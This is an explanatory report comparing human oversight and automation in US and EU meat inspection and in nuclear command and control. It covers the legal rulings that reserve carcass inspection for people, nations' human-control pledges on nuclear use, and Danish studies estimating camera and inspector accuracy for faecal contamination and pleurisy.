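# Human control versus full automation in food inspection and nuclear weapons security

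## What do food inspectors and nuclear weapons crews do, and what does "in the loop" mean?

Meat inspection and nuclear weapons operations are government functions in which trained people hold powers that no machine holds. In the United States, a government inspector, often a veterinarian, decides whether a plant may sell its meat and has the power to stop production. In nuclear operations, watch crews judge warnings of attack, only the President may order a launch, military crews carry out the order, and guards protect the weapons. Machines already do part of the work in both, and better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) could do more of it.

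Food inspection and nuclear weapons security are discussed together in large part because the US government cut staff in both fields in 2025, then moved to reverse the cuts. On 13 February, the Energy Department fired about 350 people at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs, builds and maintains American warheads, as part of a government-wide downsizing led by Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The firings lasted less than 24 hours, according to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025). *Dismissed nuclear bomb specialists recalled by Energy Department* (Natter, 2025) puts the number between 300 and 400 and cites a former head of the agency, who said such jobs need high-level clearances and training that can take 18 months or longer. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA)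 announced a 25% staff cut at 58 facilities that respond to bird flu, then reversed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let food examiners go and by May reportedly planned to hire food reviewers again.

Three days before the nuclear firings, *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) cited a *Washington Post* report on DOGE. An official who had been tracking the group told the newspaper that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". The White House and DOGE did not respond to requests for comment.

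That remark was about federal workers in general. None of these accounts shows that anyone meant AI to replace the dismissed nuclear or food staff. Brookings and Natter describe a broad and hasty downsizing, and Schneier and Sanders mention neither group. The dismissed staff were not launch crews, who belong to the armed forces, or slaughter-line inspectors. The episode explains why people began to discuss the two functions together.

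### From live animal to stamped carcass

Inspectors from USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) must be present whenever a slaughter plant is operating, according to Elizabeth Rumley of the National Agricultural Law Center. The FDA, which oversees most other food, visits its plants only occasionally. USDA reports that FSIS inspectors examined 160 million head of livestock and 9.9 billion poultry carcasses in fiscal 2025.

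Inspection staff start before slaughter by watching all livestock at rest and in motion. FSIS has them set aside any abnormal animal for a government veterinarian.

After slaughter, the plant must present each carcass in a fixed position, with livestock organs in a fixed order, so that the inspector doesn't lose time searching. USDA inspectors along the line check each carcass for signs of disease. They use their hands and knives as well as their eyes, and FSIS instructions for pigs include feeling certain lymph nodes. In August 2025 the agency proposed to end mandatory lymph node cutting and organ handling for pigs, saying these steps are unnecessary for safety and may spread contamination. Under the proposal, more of the inspection would be visual, and a camera might be able to do that part.

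FSIS's training text *Post-mortem Inspection* (2019) says the inspector may then pass each carcass, condemn it, or retain it for the veterinarian. A retained livestock carcass carries a tag that only an FSIS employee may remove, and the veterinarian makes the final decision. The plant must destroy a condemned carcass for food purposes in an inspector's presence. Many faults don't lead to condemnation. If faeces get onto a carcass, for instance, the plant must remove them promptly and to the inspector's satisfaction, and the carcass can then continue through processing.

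A carcass can look perfect and still carry Salmonella, though, so the plant must also run its own hazard controls under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant works out where contamination could enter or grow, sets limits at those points, and keeps records. Plants test for generic E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination, while the government tests for Salmonella. Official inspectors check that the controls work, and carried out 8.1 million such food safety procedures in fiscal 2025. Government laboratories analysed about 88,500 microbiological samples that year, fewer than one for every 100,000 carcasses. Testing on that scale can reveal that a plant has lost control of its process, but not whether an individual chicken is safe.

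USDA can also interrupt production. The inspector in charge can order a slower line. If a plant fails to destroy condemned meat, USDA may withdraw its inspectors, which closes the plant because it cannot lawfully operate without them. The agency keeps some control after meat leaves the plants. In fiscal 2025, it detained nearly 1.5 million pounds of noncompliant products in warehouses, shops and other outside locations.

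### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that detect an attack, support the leader's decision and carry orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American version has about 250 separate systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the demand on it as "always/never", meaning that a launch the President orders must always be possible and a launch or detonation without that order must never happen. These requirements conflict, because each lock added to prevent an unauthorized launch could also block an authorized one.

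First, satellites detect a rocket's heat within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then track the missile.

Assessment is deciding what the signals mean. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, staff combine sensor data with intelligence. Automated displays show the event, and people confirm it in voice conferences with the sensor sites. The procedure uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian body, then judges whether the information is valid and an attack on North America is in progress.

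The judgment goes to the President over an emergency conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President may take advice but needs nobody's agreement to launch. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the President less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The President can also wait, since bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive a first strike.

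To order a launch, the President proves his identity with personal codes and sends the order to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces. Coded messages then go to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers, who carry out the order. Aircraft serve as a backup channel for the messages.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes two independent electrical barriers inside the warhead itself. One opens only when it receives a signal expressing human intent, which a person has to enter because designers may not store it in the weapon. The other opens without human involvement when sensors register the expected flight path.

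Guarding the weapons is a separate job within nuclear surety, the US programme for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The Defense Department has custody of a weapon for most of its life, while NNSA moves weapons to and from the military and protects weapons and bomb material at its own sites and in transit. Sensors and patrols are meant to detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible, barriers to slow him down, and armed guards to stop him. Wherever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, at least two cleared people who know the task must be present, each able to spot a wrong action by the other.

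### Who can stop the machine

The usual vocabulary comes from weapons policy. A person is "in the loop", on a definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2012, if the weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) contrasts this with a person "on the loop", who can halt an automated action but need not approve it, and with a fully automated system. Stretched to cover meat as well as missiles, the terms come out as follows:

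- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot take the consequential action until a person approves it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Full automation:** the system senses, decides and acts with no person able to intervene in time.

A supervisor on the loop must be able to intervene in time, so one who has only two seconds to press a stop button is not on the loop in practice.

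People use these terms more loosely than this list suggests. Nuclear-armed states have pledged in various wordings to keep people in control, yet the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions for AI in nuclear operations. Cortino and Murphy explain "in the loop" as meaning that humans are the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers. That is a different idea, because a commander can be responsible for an action he never had a chance to prevent.

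The terms also usually describe a single step rather than a whole function. Suppose a plant installs a computer vision system, which uses cameras and image-recognition software to flag contamination or disease on carcasses. The system might divert suspect carcasses off the line without anyone approving each one. A veterinarian then examines every diverted carcass by hand and decides what to do with it. Nuclear warning works the same way today. Sensors and computers automatically put a launch on the display, and the NORAD commander then has to judge what it means.

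The veterinarian sees only the carcasses that the camera diverts. Nobody is in the loop for the carcasses it lets through, even though letting one through is also a consequential action. Similarly, a filter that suppressed a sensor report would leave the commander with nothing to judge.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A check can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the check detects. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it passes. The number of missed problems and false alarms also depends on the base rate, which is how common the real problem is among the cases checked.

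If 100 of 10,000 carcasses are contaminated, the base rate is 1%. A camera with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it passes 9,405 of the 9,900 clean carcasses and wrongly flags 495. An inspector who checks the 585 flagged carcasses finds contamination in 90, or about 15%. If only one of the 10,000 carcasses were contaminated, the same camera would raise about 500 false alarms and find at most one contaminated carcass.

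Nuclear attack is the extreme case. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so every warning of one has been false. Any warning from far better sensors would also have been false.

Which error is worse changes from step to step. The last column below is a judgment.

| Step | A miss | A false alarm | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-animal inspection | A sick animal goes to slaughter | A veterinarian examines a healthy animal | Miss |
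| Carcass inspection | Unfit meat gets the stamp | The plant loses time or good meat | Miss |
| Plant controls and laboratory tests | A contaminated batch goes on sale | The plant holds back or recalls a sound batch | Miss |
| Stopping the line | Faulty production continues | The plant loses output | Miss |
| Detecting a launch | Commanders lose minutes of warning | Staff check a harmless event and dismiss it | Miss |
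| Assessing an attack | The President loses the chance to launch before impact | The President hears of an attack that is not happening | False alarm |
| The President's decision | No prompt reply to a real attack | A nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked | False alarm |
| Transmission and execution | A valid order fails to get through | Crews act on an order that nobody gave | False alarm |
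| Guarding weapons | An intruder reaches a weapon | Guards turn out for a deer | Miss |

In meat inspection, a miss is worse than a false alarm at every step. In the launch chain, a miss is worse at detection, but a false alarm is worse after that. A false detection does little harm only because somebody at the next step can reject it. If a machine took over assessment and accepted whatever the sensors sent, the same false detection could end in a launch. A false alarm is worse at assessment partly because submarines could survive a first strike. A country whose whole force might be destroyed in a first strike would have more to fear from a miss.

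### What volume and reversibility change

The fiscal 2025 figures average about 18,000 livestock and more than a million birds for every hour of the year. A plant could run a camera beside its inspectors and have thousands of comparisons within days, including many on carcasses with real faults. In nuclear warning, missile tests and space launches provide similar chances to check how well satellites detect a launch. But the most important step is judging whether a launch is an attack on the United States, and that question has come up in earnest only a handful of times, in the false warnings of the Cold War.

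Errors in meat inspection are also easier to reverse. The agency can detain a bad batch or have the company recall it, if somebody notices before people eat it. Often the first sign is illness, as in the large Listeria outbreak that investigators linked to a Boar's Head plant in Virginia. Even then, officials can trace the product, halt further sales and correct the process for the next batch. Commanders can order a bomber crew to turn back, but they cannot recall a ballistic missile launched on a false warning, and the other side may retaliate before anyone has established that the warning was false.

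## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

American law requires government inspectors to examine the carcasses that slaughter plants sell as food, and in 2000 a court ruled that the Department of Agriculture could not leave that job to plant workers. In nuclear operations, the rules against handing human decisions to AI are mostly promises. Seven nuclear-armed governments have endorsed some form of human control, but some of their wording would allow a great deal of automation.

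### The inspector and the carcass

The American meat rule dates from 1907. Section 604 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the Secretary of Agriculture to have "inspectors appointed for that purpose" make "a post mortem examination and inspection of the carcasses and parts thereof". The poultry statute requires inspectors to examine "the carcass of each bird processed" and defines an inspector as a federal or state employee or official.

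In the 1990s USDA tried to change what inspectors do, partly because their senses cannot detect Salmonella or E. coli. The agency also thought that plants had little reason to remove bad carcasses when a government inspector would do it for them. It designed a trial in which plant employees would sort good carcasses from bad. Some federal inspectors would watch the employees work, and others would check random samples of the carcasses the employees had passed. The employees would start by handling defects they could trim off and eventually take over every task on the slaughter line. Three volunteer plants began the trial in September 1999.

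In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000), a group of inspectors, their union and a consumer organisation challenged a trial in which federal inspectors watched plant employees examine carcasses. The government argued that this watching counted as inspection. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and found that the inspectors were "inspecting people not carcasses". By the government's logic, Judge Randolph wrote, "umpires are pitchers because they carefully watch others throw baseballs". The court held that inspection takes close attention and a critical appraisal, and that federal inspectors must make the critical decision on whether a product is fit.

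USDA then redesigned the trial, as the D.C. Circuit described in *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002). In eleven poultry plants, employees still sorted, washed and trimmed the birds, but a federal inspector at the end of the line now examined each one before it went into the chiller. In three pig plants, inspectors at up to three points examined every head, carcass and set of organs. The union objected that this was still not a close appraisal, but the court accepted the new design because federal inspectors would personally examine each carcass leaving the line.

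The judges remarked that a statute can be clear on one question and unclear on another, and these two statutes are clear about who must inspect but much less clear about how closely they must do it. The court also warned that its approval of a trial might not extend to a permanent rule.

USDA issued a permanent rule for pigs in 2019, and consumer groups challenged it in *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They complained that plant employees now felt and cut the lymph nodes, that carcasses reached the inspectors already trimmed, and that the line had half as many inspectors as before. The judge ruled for USDA, reasoning in effect that a visual check of every head, carcass and set of organs is enough because Section 604 does not mention lymph nodes, touch or line speed.

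That check can be very quick. Under the traditional system, a plant with the maximum of seven line inspectors may process 1,106 pigs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds, according to a court brief by USDA (2025). The 2019 rule removed the speed limit for plants that joined the new system, but another federal court struck down that part because the agency had not properly considered worker safety.

The law is even looser before slaughter. Inspectors must examine every pig offered for slaughter, but employees may first remove animals that are dead, dying or plainly unfit without an inspector seeing them. At plants that sort their pigs in advance, inspectors watch all the remaining animals at rest but only about 5% to 10% of them in motion.

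### Could a camera be the inspector?

None of these rulings concerned a camera, so whether one could replace an inspector has to be inferred from the statute's wording and the courts' reasoning. A camera isn't an employee or official, and nobody can appoint it as an inspector, so a system that passed and condemned carcasses by itself would almost certainly need a new statute.

If the camera instead diverted suspect carcasses and an inspector examined only those, USDA could argue that *Glickman* was about private employees, whereas the government might own and run the camera. That would address the objection to delegating inspection to industry, but the statutes also cover the carcasses that the camera lets through, so American law requires a person to inspect those too.

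A camera could lawfully do the sorting that plant employees do now, as long as an inspector still examined every carcass afterwards. *Veneman* allows employees to remove bad carcasses before inspection, and its reasoning does not depend on the sorter being human. The change would save the plant some labour, but the government would still need an inspector on the line.

The hardest case is an inspector who looks at pictures of every carcass from an office. The California court required only a visual check, which helps USDA. But the statute refers to examining carcasses, and a picture may not show what an inspector would see by turning the carcass around. The California court also said it would defer to USDA's reasonable reading even if the statute were ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so USDA would now have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best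 one.

### Cameras under European law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* (2019) assigns carcass inspection to the "competent authorities", the public bodies responsible for inspection. Article 12 requires them to "check all external surfaces" of the carcass, including the body cavities, as well as the offal. Line speed and staff numbers must allow a proper inspection. If there are signs of a health or welfare risk in cattle, pigs or other hoofed livestock, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1447* (2025) requires the official veterinarian to carry out the relevant checks by cutting and feeling, which a camera cannot do.

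Two papers describe EU law on cameras in meat inspection differently. Sandberg, Ghidini and colleagues write in *Applications of computer vision systems for meat safety assurance in abattoirs* (2023) that EU legislation introduced in 2017–2019 allowed cameras as "complementary tools" for cattle, pigs and poultry. Alban, Lund and colleagues call in *Beyond human vision* (2026) for the law to allow "a wider use" in pigs and cattle because this is "currently only allowed for poultry". Lis Alban, of the Danish Agriculture & Food Council, and Marianne Sandberg co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the two statements concern different uses.

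Article 12 supports that reading. It applies to all species and does not mention cameras, so it neither bans a pig inspector from consulting one nor allows a camera to take over the check. For pigs and cattle, a camera may therefore assist the authorities' inspection but not replace it. Whether it may do more for poultry depends on the regulation's separate poultry rules. Inspection before slaughter is already lighter for birds, since inspectors may look at a representative sample of each flock but must inspect every pig and cow.

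A 2026 draft from the European Commission would add cameras to the regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* would let authorities use data from AI "to supplement or support" inspections before and after the slaughter of any species. The plant would first have to validate the system to the authorities' satisfaction, and the member state would have to share the results with the Commission and the other member states. The Commission presents this as a clarification. Even if the draft becomes law, inspections would still be required, because the AI data could only supplement or support them.

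### What the nuclear powers have promised

In January 2021 a US commission on AI recommended that nuclear-armed states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. States began making such pledges in 2022. The Arms Control Association has collected statements from seven countries, several of which appear in reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

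| Country | Where it made the pledge | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 nuclear policy review; 2026 treaty report | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | 2022 defence AI strategy; 2022 joint paper with the US and France | "Human political control" at all times; all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use |
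| France | 2022 joint paper, which its 2026 treaty report recalls | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use |
| China | 2024 statement with the US; 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | 2026 treaty report | Human judgment to "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | February 2026 disarmament speech | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
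| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Decisions on use, under "meaningful human control" |

The Chinese entry for 2024 comes from a meeting that November, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pakistan called human control a principle that it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse", which falls short of a promise about its own weapons. But Pakistan, like the United States, Britain and France, also endorsed the broader "informing and executing" wording at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea.

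The US Congress has adopted a version too. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise", among other things, "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. An Arms Control Association factsheet still cited the section in July 2026 and mentioned no later amendment, though this is weak evidence that Congress hasn't changed it. The Trump administration restated the human-in-the-loop policy in its May 2026 treaty report.

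### What the words would rule out

Suppose a computer alone judges that an attack is under way and recommends a response to the President, who approves it. This arrangement would comply with the Biden-Xi statement, because a person decided to use nuclear weapons. It would also comply with the human-action clause in section 1638, which covers carrying out a decision but not the information behind it. It would break the British and French pledge if judging that an attack is under way counts as "critical to informing" the decision, and it is hard to see how it would not.

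The Biden-Xi wording would permit a system in which officers assess the attack, the President decides, and computers then launch the missiles without any crew. Such a system would go against Section 1638 and the "informing and executing" pledges. Their broader wording therefore protects the roles of people who act before and after the President's decision, including the NORAD commander who judges whether an attack is real. Under the Biden-Xi wording alone, the President could be the only human left in the chain, with nobody to tell him that the warning was false.

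Even the broader wording is hard to apply to smaller tasks. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission and helps to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". The command also does non-nuclear work, so the remark does not show that AI interprets attack warnings. If AI did interpret them, the government could say that an officer still reads the results. The government that made the pledge also decides whether filtering out a sensor report counts as a "critical" action.

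The American wording changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. In the earlier version, the United States promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions. In the later one, it promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing them. Dropping "critical" seems to widen the promise, but the new version also drops "all actions", so a government could claim to meet it with one person somewhere in the process.

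"Human control" is a vaguer term than "in the loop". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that one country may take it to mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. They also find that states have not yet defined which specific actions must remain under human oversight. In its white paper, China also says that people should take "ultimate responsibility", but a person can be responsible for a launch without controlling it.

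Russia has used the lack of definitions to argue against international rules. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some force, since no one can show that a country has broken a rule whose terms have no agreed meaning. The same objection applies equally to Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgment. Russia also cites strict oversight by its highest leaders, but it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering retaliation if those leaders were dead.

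### Who can enforce the rule

Section 604 specifies what the Secretary of Agriculture "shall" do and who must do it. When USDA departed from these requirements, the inspectors' union sued and the agency had to change its trial programme. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later reported that USDA stationed at least one federal inspector near the end of each slaughter line in the programme to comply with the ruling.

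Enforcement depends on someone having the right to sue. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in New York dismissed animal welfare groups' challenge to the 2019 pig rule because the groups lacked that right, according to the National Law Review's *2nd Circuit Finds Animal Groups Lack Standing to Challenge Swine Rule* (2026). The California court had allowed consumer groups to sue over the same rule, then ruled against them. A plaintiff whose case is heard can insist on an inspector at the line, but probably not on a slower line or a more thorough examination.

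For nuclear weapons, the nearest equivalent is section 1638, which states policy using the verb "should". Its clause on human action does not identify an official who must act or a step that a machine may not perform. An officer who believed that software had taken over assessing attacks could complain to superiors or to Congress, but would have little basis in that clause for a lawsuit. The other American commitments are policies that a later administration can rewrite.

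Foreign governments are even less able to check that a person makes the decision. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. Inspectors can count missiles, but a computer that advises an officer may look much the same from outside as one that has replaced him. Neither China nor the United States can check whether the other's officers really judged a warning. By contrast, everyone working on a slaughter line can see when the USDA inspector is absent.

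## Do cameras or trained inspectors find more contaminated carcasses?

At a Danish pig slaughterhouse in 2024, cameras found about 32% of the carcasses that were soiled with faeces and official inspectors found about 22%, so both missed most of them. Nobody knows which carcasses were really contaminated, so these percentages come from a statistical model, whose assumptions may be wrong. Studies of other plants and species mostly favour cameras too, though few compared a camera with an inspector on a working line.

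### How a camera system works

The Danish Technological Institute, a research organisation, built the system in that comparison. *Cameras and AI to enhance the meat inspection process*, by Lund, Dam and colleagues, describes four towers around the slaughter line just before the inspection platform, each with three cameras that recorded visible and near-infrared light. The system took 24 images of each carcass. A 2025 version takes 36 with 18 ordinary colour cameras.

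The images go to neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. To train them, staff at the institute first marked the contamination on thousands of photographs. During training, a network predicts where the contamination is, compares its prediction with the marks, and adjusts its numbers to reduce the error. After many passes through the photographs, it can locate contamination on a carcass it has never processed. But because it learns from the marks, it will tend to miss any kind of smear that the staff habitually missed.

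*Validation of Computer Vision Systems for Detecting Meat Inspection Findings* (Alban, Lund and colleagues, 2025) describes the two networks in the Danish system. One handled two images of the pelvic region and was trained on 3,037 photographs of contamination. The other handled the remaining 22 images and was trained on 1,626 marked photographs. Clean photographs are much easier to collect, so the developers drew a new random batch for each training pass, 3,000 for the first network and 800 for the second.

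A network of this kind gives each new image a score, and its developers set the threshold at which the system flags an image. Lowering the threshold catches more contamination but also causes more false alarms.

The system displays detections on a monitor and marks the exact spot so that an operator can remove the contamination, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *Pig carcass AI vision checker*. It does not trim or condemn anything itself.

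### Scoring without an answer key

Researchers usually score a test against a gold standard, a reference that is always right. There is none for faeces on a pig carcass. Experts disagree with one another, and the Danish line carried 428 carcasses an hour, about one every eight seconds, which is too fast for an expert to examine each one slowly. A laboratory swab wouldn't show whether a carcass had faeces on it, because clean skin carries bacteria too.

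If researchers treat the inspectors' judgments as always correct, a camera can never score better than the inspectors, because every contaminated carcass that it finds and they miss counts as a false alarm. Lund and colleagues did this calculation for comparison and put the camera's specificity at 93%, against 97% when they allowed for inspectors' mistakes.

The Danish researchers instead used Bayesian latent class modelling, where the latent, or hidden, fact is whether a carcass is really contaminated. They treated the camera and the inspectors as two imperfect tests and estimated how accurate each was from how often they agreed.

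Every carcass falls into one of four groups, because both tests flag it, only the camera does, only the inspectors do, or neither does. Suppose a share *p* of the carcasses is contaminated. Call the camera's sensitivity and specificity Se₁ and Sp₁, and the inspectors' Se₂ and Sp₂. If the two make their errors independently, the share of carcasses that both flag should be:

*p* × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

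The first half counts contaminated carcasses that both catch, and the second half counts clean ones that both wrongly flag. Similar formulas give the other three groups.

One day of data is not enough to tell whether cameras or inspectors find more contaminated carcasses. There are five unknowns, but the four groups give only three independent numbers, because their shares must add up to 100%. A second day with a different contamination rate gives three more numbers and adds only that rate as an unknown, making six numbers for six unknowns. The second day helps because true detections rise and fall with contamination, while false alarms hardly change.

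Data from more days makes the estimates more certain. In *Automated Detection of Chronic Pleurisy in Pigs*, Olsen, Lund and colleagues (2026) treated each of 15 days as a separate population, which gave them 45 numbers from which to estimate 19 unknowns.

The model is Bayesian, so the researchers begin with a range of values they consider possible. A computer then samples hundreds of thousands of combinations of these values, favouring those that best match the actual counts. The middle sampled value is the estimate, and the central 95% of sampled values form the interval around it. The approach is older than the cameras. *Evaluation of sensitivity and specificity of routine meat inspection* (2010) had already applied latent class analysis to ordinary Danish pig inspection.

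Three assumptions carry the result:

- Contamination must vary from day to day, or the extra days add nothing.
- Each test must stay equally good throughout. That is doubtful for inspectors, who rotate and get tired.
- The two tests must make their errors independently.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. Cameras and people both easily detect a broad smear on the outside of a carcass and struggle to detect a speck in a fold, so they probably miss many of the same carcasses. The model would attribute some of the extra agreement to accuracy and tend to overestimate both sensitivities. The true figures could be even lower than 32% and 22%.

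### The Danish result

The study covered 69,215 carcasses over 16 working days. Alban and colleagues report these estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Camera | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 31.6% (27.6–39.1%) | 22.0% (17.6–28.9%) |
| Specificity | 97.9% (96.1–99.9%) | 99.3% (98.2–100%) |

The camera is probably more sensitive than the inspectors, but the two sensitivity intervals overlap slightly, so this is not certain. An earlier analysis by Lund and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 31% for the camera and 20% for inspectors. It covered 71,298 pigs, probably including many of the same animals, so it adds little independent support.

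The camera also raised more false alarms, which complicates the comparison because flagging more carcasses tends to catch more dirty ones. Detection theory offers a rough way to compare how well the camera and the inspectors tell dirty carcasses from clean ones, regardless of how readily they flag them. It assumes that the signs of contamination follow one bell curve for clean carcasses and another, higher on the scale, for dirty ones. The distance between the two curves, called d′, measures how well they can be told apart. It is about 1.6 standard deviations for the camera and 1.7 for the inspectors.

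If that assumption holds, and the camera's threshold were raised until it gave as few false alarms as the inspectors did, it would find only about 18% of the contaminated carcasses, slightly fewer than they found. The intervals for specificity are too wide to show which is better at distinguishing contaminated carcasses from clean ones. At the threshold the developers chose, though, the camera probably found more contaminated carcasses than the inspectors did. A low threshold makes sense in meat inspection, because a miss is worse than a false alarm.

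Oil on the carcasses caused some of the false alarms. The camera reported faeces on 29.6% of the carcasses on which inspectors had recorded oil, and on 7.2% of those without oil. Alban and colleagues don't consider this a serious fault because the plant has to remove oil as well.

The inspectors were also looking for abscesses and other faults, while the camera's score depended only on faeces. The study measured how much contamination inspectors record during normal work, which may be less than they could find if they looked for nothing else.

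All the carcasses came from one slaughterhouse. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, a 2026 review, validation at a single plant is not enough because lighting, camera position and line speed all affect performance. The people who ran the study also had an interest in the outcome, as they included staff of the institute that built the system and of the Danish Agriculture & Food Council, an industry body that wants the law to allow wider use of cameras.

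### What this means for 10,000 carcasses

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 carcasses are contaminated, so that 200 are dirty and 9,800 are clean. The Danish estimates would then give the following results:

| Who flags the carcass | Dirty carcasses found | Clean carcasses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 63 | 206 |
| Inspectors | 44 | 69 |
| Either one | 93 | 273 |

The last row assumes that the camera and the inspectors make errors independently. The camera misses 68.4% of the contaminated carcasses and the inspectors miss 78%, so together they miss 53.4% and find about 93 of the 200. They would find only 63 if the camera also caught every carcass that the inspectors caught, and 107 if they never caught the same one, which would still let nearly half of the contaminated carcasses through.

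The camera and the inspectors together find more contaminated carcasses than either does alone, provided the inspectors check as carefully as they would without the camera. An operator at the monitor would find dirt on about one in four of the carcasses the camera flags, compared with about two in five correct flags for the inspectors.

The 2% is only an assumption, and the Danish counts suggest a much higher rate. Inspectors recorded no faecal contamination on 66,811 carcasses, but the camera flagged 4,981 of them. If the camera's specificity was 97.9%, at most about 1,400 of those flags were false alarms, so inspectors missed contamination on more than 3,500 carcasses. The camera also detects only about a third of contaminated carcasses, so it would have missed others. Across the study's intervals, these figures imply that at least a tenth of the carcasses had some contamination, though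 much of it may have been tiny.

If 15% of the 10,000 carcasses were contaminated, the camera would find 474 of the contaminated ones and wrongly flag about 179 clean ones. Nearly three in four flags would be correct. To predict how much work the flags will create, a plant therefore needs to know what share of its carcasses are contaminated, which it cannot measure directly.

### Do other pig studies agree?

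The same Danish group tested cameras on chronic pleurisy, the scarring that lung disease leaves on the lining of the chest. Olsen and colleagues compared inspectors' records with camera results for 85,413 carcasses over 15 days, using 16 images of each carcass. All three neural networks they tested had higher sensitivity than the inspectors, and the one with the highest image resolution did best. The inspectors again raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity close to 100% against about 98% for the cameras.

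The pleurisy result matters more to farmers than to people who eat the meat. Pleurisy scars show that a herd has had lung disease, but since June 2025 official inspectors in Denmark have not considered healed cases relevant.

*Automated detection and scoring of pleurisy in Norwegian slaughtered pigs* reports a similar gap from a trial in which an AI system recorded pleurisy in 9.80% of pigs and inspection staff in 5.18%. Veterinarians also examined the digital images, and the system's sensitivity and specificity measured against their judgments were both above 95%, which is some evidence that the higher count was not just false alarms. The veterinarians saw only the images, so this check would not reveal lesions that the camera had failed to capture.

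Results from Germany are less encouraging. Tholen, Kirse and colleagues, in *Detection of carcass contamination using video image analysis during industrial pig slaughter*, tested five cameras on a line that can handle 12,000 pigs a day. They trained the software to find gut contents, stomach contents, bile and grease from the overhead rail. The images showed even pinhead-sized spots, but the software agreed with an expert's judgment of the images in only 60% of cases.

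The experts also had trouble agreeing. Those who looked at the carcasses on site agreed with those who looked at pictures 73% of the time. Tholen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.12, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They expect more training images to improve the results, and for now recommend using the system to pick out suspect carcasses and support inspectors.

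Sensitivities of 20% to 30% are unusually low compared with the rest of the literature. Sandberg and colleagues reviewed 62 articles on slaughterhouse cameras, 53 of them on broiler chickens, and most of the reported sensitivities and specificities were above 80%. But only three articles compared a system with the official veterinarian in real time, so the others could not show whether a camera would do better than the veterinarian.

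A network can also score well because the test is too easy, for example, if it is tested on new pictures of carcasses it was trained on. Tushar and Mostafa (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in poultry processing*, warn that many studies split their images at random, which may put pictures of the same carcass in both the training and test sets. They recommend testing on whole flocks, days or plants kept out of the training data.

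### Chickens at three or four a second

Cameras have a more obvious advantage with chickens. A modern line can carry more than 12,000 birds an hour, which gives an inspector about a third of a second for each one.

Tushar and Mostafa describe a system that used visible and near-infrared light to scan more than 100,000 chicken carcasses on a commercial line, at 140 a minute. It correctly classified over 99% of the wholesome birds and over 96% of the unwholesome ones. These figures are far better than the Danish pig system's, but judging whether a whole bird is fit is a different task from finding a small smear of faeces. The developers also built the model from 5,549 wholesome carcasses but only 93 unwholesome ones. At 140 birds a minute, even a 1% error rate on wholesome birds would produce about 84 false flags an hour.

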